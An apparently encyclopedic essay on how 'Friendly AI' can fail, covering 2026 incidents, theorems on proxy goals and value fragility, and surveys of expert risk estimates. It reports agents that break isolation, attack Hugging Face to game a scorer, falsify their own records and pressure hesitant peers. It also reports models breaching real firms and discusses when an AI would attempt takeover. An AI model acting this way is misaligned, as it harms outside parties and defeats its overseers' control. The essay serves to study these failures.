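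OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and to get online. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

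The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without using the required flaws. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got each code. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so they could have submitted the codes and received full marks. Instead, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so they could trick it.

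People noticed parts of this early but did not understand how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings the company missed or failed to act on. An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, according to OpenAI's technical report. After agents overloaded an internal service on 4 July, the company paused its cybersecurity tests, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.

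Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's security monitoring detected suspicious activity on its own systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

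The attack had mostly ended by then, partly by luck. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until the company began stopping the tests on 19 July.

The failure was recoverable by the 2001 definitions. OpenAI stopped the agents, locked away the research model and began changing how it trains and monitors its models. But the agents had gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and some had tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although every example they found was a small and obvious test. Without reliable records, engineers may not find out what they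 need to correct. In 2001 Yudkowsky had recommended a "flight recorder" that saves everything an AI receives to memory that nobody can overwrite.

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so this claim does not show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of failure.

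### What the agents understood and what they wanted

The attack supports Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring. Each agent was clearly instructed to use only the specified flaw. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked very hard to get around it. Many also recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. This shows that an AI can understand an instruction and still disobey it, though it does not refute Loosemore for every possible design.

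Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Their refusal did not prevent the attack. Yudkowsky had advised designers not to count on a population of AIs to restrain its worst members, and to assume that one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage.

One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline. For situations like this, Yudkowsky had proposed "ethical injunctions", rules that an AI would never break. Even if breaking one seemed fully justified, the AI would refuse because its reasoning would more likely be wrong.

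What the agents wanted is much harder to establish. Wijk and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in learning about or reaching the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. But written reasoning may leave out some of what drives a model's behaviour. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to sort it. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

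A desire for a high score does not explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI suspects that training had rewarded some forms of cheating, and that teaching agents to cooperate on shared tasks had led them to cooperate where they should not. From the outside, such habits can look the same as a settled goal, just as Dana's umbrella could reflect either a habit or a wish to stay dry.

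The evidence counts against some explanations, such as malice. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, says that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Neither observation shows that the agents had good goals, and the attack could succeed without malice.

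### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Each model had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment run by an outside company. Anthropic found these cases after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

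Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

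All three models wrongly assumed that they were still inside a simulation. This matches one of the causes in Yudkowsky's definition, a false belief about the world. The tests asked the models to break into practice targets, so a model that mistook a real company for a practice target may have had no goal of harming anyone. But these cases do not show that the models would have stopped if they had known the target was real.

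The failures were recoverable, since Anthropic could still halt the tests and change them. But the earliest case dated from April, and Anthropic found it about three months later by reading transcripts, so its ability to correct the failure was of little use until then.

### Noticing a failure sooner

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it intended to release. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning.

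For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. In June, before this rule, the staff on call let the test continue after an alarm. The rule helps only if the monitor detects the failure.

Stopping a model does not reveal why it went wrong. A model that repeatedly exceeds its authorised limits might be pursuing a goal that conflicts with them, or it might have misunderstood them. Training might also have made it so persistent that it keeps going when it should stop. Any of these faults could set off the same alarm, but they would need different remedies.

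### Whether these were failures of Friendliness

Yudkowsky's definition of a failure covers only mistakes by an "otherwise Friendly" AI, and nobody had shown that any of these models was Friendly. If a model had behaved well only because it had never faced a tempting opportunity to misbehave, it was never Friendly. Calling the incident a failure of Friendliness would then wrongly suggest that the model was sound apart from one mistake.

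Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" both for an AI designed to be Friendly and for one that is currently Friendly. OpenAI and Anthropic try to train their public models to behave well, so these models loosely fit the first meaning, although they lack the goal structure he described. OpenAI's research model is a more doubtful case because the company never meant to release it, but Wijk and colleagues understood that nobody had built it to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

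"Technical failure" is a better description, at least of the attack on Hugging Face. It requires only that a system does not work as its makers believe, and OpenAI believed that its agents would stay isolated and keep to their tasks. People can also judge whether such a failure was catastrophic by whether anyone could still correct the AI, without knowing whether it ever wanted to be Friendly. In the July cases, the companies could still correct the AI.

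### What case reports can show

One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure can happen. The July 2026 case showed that AI agents can coordinate an attack that no person ordered. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of serious misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

Case reports are much less informative about how often such failures happen. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs are a rate of about one in 47,000. But some of those runs may have had no internet access, which would have made this failure impossible, and the review may have missed other cases. The runs were also tests of hacking, which few ordinary users ask for. The rate can change greatly with the circumstances. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise its systems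 fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

The failure rate in the attack on Hugging Face depends heavily on which agents one counts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. But over 90% of the agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. The agents also recruited and encouraged one another, so their failures were not independent, and for estimating a rate the attack is closer to one event than to 700.

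The cases also cannot show what a more capable AI would have done. It might have recognised that its task was impossible and said so, or it might have hidden the attack for longer and prevented OpenAI from stopping it. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and it is a reasonable ground for taking precautions, but it does not predict what future AIs will do.

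METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would try to find out what motivated the behaviour and how training produced those motives. Companies could also use the log to work out how common these failures are, provided they recorded how many of the runs they checked had no incidents.

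## What a nearly Friendly AI could cost

Suppose that, unlike in the July 2026 incidents, nobody can correct an AI any more, and its goals are almost right. Yudkowsky thinks that some small faults in its goals would leave a future with almost none of the value of a perfect one, even though most machines with a small fault still do most of their job. Mathematical models support him under certain conditions, and much of the disagreement is about whether a real AI would meet those conditions.

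### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals that inherit human morality in reliable detail shape it. He imagines a mind that has nearly every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. This mind finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

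Yudkowsky rejects the objection that any intelligent mind would have boredom because it is useful. He argues that every mind benefits from exploration, which means trying new options in case one is better, but only up to a point. Suppose an AI has a billion moments to fill. Experiences score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood, and the AI has to try one to learn its score. Once it has found a very good experience, trying a new one scores about 50 points less on average than repeating the best one. Early on, exploring is still worthwhile, because the AI can repeat a slightly better experience in every remaining moment. After roughly 30,000 trials, the best experience is so close to 100 that more searching would lower the AI's total score. The AI then repeats that experience for the other 99.997% of its moments, whereas a person would still want variety.

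Yudkowsky restated the argument in a 2011 conference paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. A commenter on its announcement objected that efficient optimisers do show boredom while most possibilities are still unexplored. That is true, and an AI that always had better experiences left to find might never settle into repetition. But its variety would be a side effect of the search, so it would end once the AI stopped searching.

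*Value is Fragile* gives two more examples. One mind values the feelings people enjoy but not what the feelings are about, so it feels as if it has made a great discovery when it has not. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know whether the second kind of mind was possible.

He claimed that more than one possible omission would be fatal, but not that all of them would be. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he picked out sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He added that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just those three. So even in his view, a mind could differ from ours in many ways and still create something worthwhile. The outcome depends on which value is missing, and we cannot learn from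 a thought experiment how likely an AI is to lack one of the vital ones.

### A model of proxy goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied omissions from an AI's goal mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and people are better off when any of them rises. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The AI receives a proxy goal that covers some of these attributes but not all. It then changes the world step by step, and its proxy score either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without end.

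If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the AI could still reduce it to increase an attribute that the goal includes.

One example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the AI to raise revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The total rises at first, and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the AI keeps going until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero. The total is then about 14, lower than at the start, although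 the AI's own score, revenue plus engagement, has risen from 2 to about 14.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in the 1970s: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. Their theorem has two conditions:

- For any level of true value, the affordable states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worse than that level.
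- At least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

If both hold, the AI eventually pushes the world below any level of value people name. This happens with any proxy that leaves something out, however the AI goes about its work.

### Two goods and a budget

In a simpler example, an AI splits a budget of 100 between two goods, and its goal mentions only the first. The loss depends on how people value the two goods, so the table gives the true value of each split under three assumptions about what they want.

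| First good | Second good | Sum of the amounts | Sum of their square roots | Sum of their natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | 100 | 10.0 | −4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 | no lower limit |

If people care only about the total amount, the two goods are interchangeable, like two brands of rice, and the AI's mistake does no harm. If value is instead the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Losing the second good completely then lowers the value to 29% below that of an even split, which is bad but limited.

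With logarithms, every tenfold cut in the second good removes another 2.3 points, however little of it is left. The first good can add at most 0.7 points in return, by doubling from 50 to 100. The goods are then more like food and water, since no amount of one makes up for having none of the other. Yudkowsky claims in his discussion of boredom that variety is like this, because making an experience better can't compensate for having only that experience.

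The table also shows why the second condition of the theorem matters. If a law reserved five units of the budget for the second good, the sum of the logarithms would fall only to 6.2. The philosopher Sven Neth makes this point against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In his example with two goods, the best possible total is about 6.6, and an AI that pursues only one of them ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at 6, but a small gain if it started at 4.

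Neth also thinks their first condition is too strict, because it excludes any measure of value that has a worst possible score. Proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get, as in the square-root example. He suggests a simpler condition, that some attribute missing from the goal is above its minimum today and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, an AI that fully maximises the proxy will leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. Many people would say that any world with freedom or consciousness at its minimum would be worse than today's. Neth's result is about the long run, though, and doesn't establish how soon things would get worse.

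### Changing the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is an AI that leaves everything its goal doesn't mention unchanged. If the goal correctly values the attributes it does mention, any gain in the AI's score is then a real gain for people. But it is hard to get an AI to preserve many things that nobody has written down.

The second remedy is for people to keep updating the AI's goal. This is useless if the AI might immediately destroy an attribute missing from its goal for a tiny gain, because people would have to switch it off before it did anything. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. People can then make steady progress by telling the AI to raise whichever attributes benefit most from an extra unit of resources.

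Suppose true value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of two goods, and the budget is split 80 to 20 between them. One more unit of the first good adds about 0.06, and one more unit of the second adds about 0.11. People should therefore tell the AI to raise the second good, and stop it at 50 to 50. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if costs and values have a suitably smooth shape.

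Neth objects that people would have to measure how much every attribute matters at every stage. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the cruder rule of stopping the AI when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better goal. That rule doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it works only if people notice the decline and the AI lets them stop it.

### When the goal leaves nothing out

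An AI might instead have a goal that includes everything people value, with small errors. The loss then depends on where the errors are, but it is small if they are small for every possible state of the world. Suppose people and the AI both score each state from 0 to 1, and their scores never differ by more than 0.01. The AI picks the state it scores highest. It may overrate that state by 0.01 and underrate the one people score highest by 0.01, so people lose at most 0.02.

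No test can check every case. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask what can go wrong if an AI passes a weaker test and then optimises without limit. In their first example, an AI sets two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People score them 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but scores the crash at 1, so it chooses the crash. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and an AI could agree with people about all but one of them and still choose the worst.

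Cross and colleagues prove that the same problem arises when the world varies continuously. For any test that allows disagreement in even a tiny fraction of cases, some set of values passes the test and leads to the worst possible outcome. They construct such a set by adding a very narrow spike to human values at the state people like least. A test that samples states at random will probably miss the spike, but an AI that searches for the highest score will find it.

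For example, an AI that runs a restaurant may correctly care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trade one against the other at the wrong rate. In the worst case, it serves as many meals as it can and lets satisfaction fall to nothing.

The two-goods budget suggests that a wrong weight is often less harmful than an omission. Suppose the AI values both goods but gives the first ten times its proper weight. If value is the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, the AI splits the budget about 91 to 9, and true value falls from 7.8 to 6.7. The AI never lets the second good run out, because it values each additional unit more as the good becomes scarcer. But if it wrongly treated the goods as interchangeable, it would spend everything on the first.

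These theorems show that disastrous near-copies of human values exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is unnatural and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. In a plainer account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, Cross explains why the probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate. Training may favour simple goals, but simplicity again depends on the choice of programming language, and that choice can make a catastrophe look almost certain or almost impossible.

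Some harmful errors are less contrived than a spike. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines goals that add a small reward for a step toward success. Suppose an AI gets 100 points each time it completes a project, and each project takes 100 days, so it averages one point a day. Its designers also give it five points for each day on which it has enough money to proceed. The AI scores highest by raising the money and never spending it. A person who thinks of money as a good sign could easily write such a goal.

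*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that under realistic conditions a trained model will always deviate from its intended objective, however well people specify it. If that is right, the useful question is which deviations an AI can have without causing a disaster.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but ask what a model would have to include to test it. Simple models may be unable to do so, and they suspect that an adequate model might be too complicated to analyse.

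### Getting close enough

Several writers think that designers don't have to get an AI's goals exactly right. Bostrom ended a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) by arguing that they should aim for a reliable AI rather than an ideal one. He thought an AI with sound foundations would recognise its own faults, gradually repair them, and end up doing as much good as one that had been perfect from the beginning. He had to assume, as Yudkowsky did in 2001, that the part of the AI that recognises faults is sound. A mind without boredom wouldn't see its endless repetition as a mistake, because it would be doing well by its own standards.

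In 2017 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar argument about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it and to help them do so. He described a broad "basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever it starts. An AI that mostly wants to help people correct it will tell them about its remaining faults, so it becomes easier to correct over time.

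Correction brings an AI closer to friendliness only if each round removes more error than it adds. Suppose an AI starts with an error of 0.1, and each round halves the error but then adds 0.01. The error falls to 0.06, then 0.04, and eventually settles at 0.02. If each round instead makes the error 10% worse, because the AI has learned to hide its faults from the people checking it, the error reaches ten times its original size after about 25 rounds. Christiano's argument therefore holds only if the AI starts inside the basin, where correction works, and people can tell a real correction from a faked one. The OpenAI agents that tried to falsify their own records may have been outside any such basin, although they weren't built to Christiano's design.

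Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility of value in a 2022 essay of counterarguments to the case for AI risk. She pointed out that people's values differ, and may still differ after long reflection, so human values cover a region and not a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future under its control should be no worse, on average, than one under the control of some other person.

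Grace's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks every small difference is fatal, because they would also have to expect a stranger's ideal future to be worthless. But the argument holds only if the AI's errors resemble the differences between people. Nearly everyone gets bored and feels pain, so an AI that lacked either trait would fall outside the range of human variation, even if it agreed with people about everything else.

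Grace has also compared values with faces. A programmer describing a human face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs draw noses without anyone listing them. An AI that learns values from examples might similarly pick up boredom along with the rest. This is a good reply to the worry that a designer will leave a value off a list, but it is weaker against an AI that searches for extremes. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas a search for the image that a face detector scores highest can end in a pattern that no person would call a face.

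### How hard the AI pushes

In a 2024 discussion of value fragility, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a small difference in values matters much unless the AI optimises in an extreme way. Paperclips and human happiness have almost nothing in common, so even a mild pursuit of paperclips produces little happiness. But an AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty will behave much like an honest one in most situations. It will behave differently mainly when it searches very hard through unusual options.

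People who expect a nearly Friendly AI to be harmless on these grounds have to assume that a superintelligence would hold back. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that hold back, such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, ranks them by how well they serve its goal, and picks at random from, say, the top 1% instead of taking the best. Suppose one ordinary action in a million is a disaster. Even if every disaster ranks in the top 1%, the quantilizer has only a one-in-10,000 chance of picking one, while an AI that always took the highest-ranked action might pick a disaster every time. But that is the risk for a single choice, so a quantilizer that made a million such choices could still cause about a hundred disasters.

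Carlsmith also finds that people often expect it to help if many AIs with different values share power, but he has not found a convincing reason to think so. If one AI fills its share of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and another with thumbtacks, people gain nothing from the variety. A balance of power might stop any one AI from going to extremes, though he could not think of a good example.

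Fragility may also affect whether an AI tries to take over. If a slight difference in values makes an AI's ideal future worthless to people, people's ideal future may be equally worthless to the AI. Suppose an AI rates a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. If it rates a future under human control at 0.6, it gains from an attempt only if its chance of success is above 60%, but if it rates that future at 0.05, any chance above 5% is enough. An AI that was reasonably content with a human future, or that objected to the means of taking over, would be much safer even if its goals were imperfect.

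This reassurance fails if taking over is easy. An AI that rated the human future at 0.99 would still gain from a takeover certain to succeed. Carlsmith notes that the argument could apply even to an AI with excellent values, unless those values included a strong objection to taking power.

### Outcomes worse than extinction

A near miss can also be mild. In Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), an AI makes everyone young and healthy. It also concludes that men and women would be happier apart, so it sends the men to Mars and the women to Venus and gives them artificial companions designed to suit them. The hero has lost his wife and is horrified. Nobody is starving or in pain, and many real lives are worse. But the AI has overridden what people wanted, despite the more than one hundred precautions its builder took.

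A few writers fear near misses that are far worse. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argued in an essay that a slightly misaligned AI could cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with people. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no use for conscious minds, so it might kill everyone and leave a universe with little suffering in it. An AI that has learned to care about minds might keep billions of people alive, or create trillions more, and make them suffer because it is wrong about how to treat them.

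Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor describe some of the ways this could happen in a 2017 paper on risks of astronomical suffering, which they define as severe suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. A superintelligence could cause such suffering without malice. It might run detailed simulations of people to predict their behaviour, and the simulated people might suffer. Parts of its own software might also be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor also thought that a well-designed superintelligence could prevent such suffering.

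Tomasik concluded that partial progress on alignment could make things worse. In the invented figures below, safety research makes both a good outcome and a terrible near miss more likely.

| | Good outcome | Extinction | Terrible near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 15% | 80% | 5% |
| After the research | 25% | 60% | 15% |

If a good outcome counts as +1, extinction as 0 and a terrible near miss as −2, the research lowers the expected value from 0.05 to −0.05 and so does harm. If the near miss counts as only −0.5, the research raises the expected value from 0.125 to 0.175. Whether the research helps therefore depends on how bad the near miss is and how much more likely the research makes it. Nobody has evidence to determine either number, and many people would also reject a value of zero for human extinction.

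The argument is speculative. It assumes that an AI gains lasting control of the future, and that either software can suffer or the AI keeps a great many people alive. It also assumes that terrible errors are common among near misses. The mind without boredom is a near miss too, but its future is dull and contains no suffering.

One small incident shows how a system can end up pursuing the opposite of its intended goal. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI reported that a programming error had reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model to write text that people rated highly. Raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write it. It could fail this way only because it had learned something about what people disliked. The researchers were asleep and found out when the training had finished.

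An article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky published much of his later work on alignment, recommends keeping an AI's design far away from any design that would produce something worse than death. If an AI contains a complete description of what people value, reversing a single sign would make it pursue the opposite. The article considers adding a decoy to the goal, a harmless object that the goal rates as worse than anything else. If the sign were reversed, the AI would fill the universe with that object instead of suffering. The decoy would not help if the error reversed only the part of the goal that concerned people.

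According to the article, it is safer to leave most human values out of the first powerful AIs and give them limited tasks. This seems to contradict *Value is Fragile*, which warns against leaving out even one value. The two are consistent only if the limited AI never decides what the future contains, so its designers would have to make sure people could still stop it.

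## What experts estimate, and how much risk to accept

Anyone who builds a powerful AI without a guarantee of friendliness accepts some chance of disaster. To decide whether that is reasonable, people need an estimate of the chance and a rule for how large a chance is acceptable. Most estimates come from surveys of researchers.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high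 figures.

About 68% of these researchers thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. But nearly half of those optimists saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question doubled to 10%.

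Opinion had probably changed less than the median's doubling from 5% to 10% suggests, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump that far when a fairly small part of the sample changes its mind. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there.

The question also covers more than failures of Friendliness. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use an obedient AI to design a virus would include that risk in their answer.

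### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10%, twice the median for AI advances in general. But losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

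The fourth survey has a similar puzzle about dates. Researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, their date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Even the format of the answer affects the estimate. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, among people who answered in the form "1 in X". Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may type "1%" as a small number without meaning one in a hundred.

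Surveys also differ in how bad an outcome has to be to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Its 272 experts considered 24 risks, including unemployment, environmental harm and dangerous AI capabilities.

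| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No time limit | Median 10% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), May–June 2026 | Same | By 2050 | Median 70% |
| General public, May–June 2026 | Same | By 2050 | 35% |
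| Delphi experts, late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Over 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changes, and for five with practical precautions |

The 62% and the 10% are compatible, because an AI-assisted cyberattack could easily do $100 billion of damage without threatening the species.

People tend to leave out these details when they repeat the figures. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the researchers' 10% was for a wider category that includes futures where people survive but permanently lose power.

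### Who chooses to answer

About 90% of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. The share of all invited researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 95%, if they all would have given at least 10%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the replies alone where the true share lies between them.

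The bias could run in either direction. People worried about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may instead include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where it looked for participants.

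A self-selected audience can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event about AI risk, which adapted the AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The organisers had added the condition that AI development continues unimpeded, which may explain part of the difference, but people who attend such an event are also likely to be worried already.

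Specialists disagree in small polls too. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to give a figure.

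The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité* reports that more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. But according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and the danger respondents named most often for the next ten years was malicious use by people.

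### Why these figures are not measurements

The 3/*n* rule needs a series of trials, and none exists for the arrival of superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

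Forecasters can show skill on questions that resolve soon, such as next year's benchmark scores, but that is weak evidence that they can predict a unique event decades away. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers. That range leaves out seven people who answered zero.

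Taking the median of many guesses cancels errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares, such as a wrong assumption about how AI will develop. The surveys show that many people who know the field don't consider disaster a remote possibility, but a developer can't use them to determine whether the risk from a particular AI is 3% or 13%.

### A rule for when to launch

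In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed a way to decide when to launch an AI that might not be perfect. Ideally, the AI would be clearly less likely to go wrong than a human mind that had made itself superintelligent. If nobody could show that, its makers should launch it when the risk that more work on it would remove is small compared with the risk of something else destroying civilisation in the meantime. Those other threats include biological weapons, military nanotechnology and somebody else's unfriendly AI.

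Suppose a year's delay removes two percentage points of AI risk and adds half a point of other risk. The makers should wait, because total risk falls by 1.5 points. Now suppose the AI risk starts at 10% and each further year of work removes half as much risk as the year before, because the makers fix the easiest problems first.

| Years of delay | AI risk at launch | Other risk run while waiting | Total |
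|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 7% | 1% | 8% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 1.5% | 8% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 2% | 8.25% |

In the third year, the work removes half a point of risk and the delay adds half a point, so the makers gain nothing by waiting longer. (Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts the cases in which both disasters would have happened.) Yudkowsky's wording is a little more cautious, because he wanted the remaining benefit of delay to be small, not merely equal to the risk it adds.

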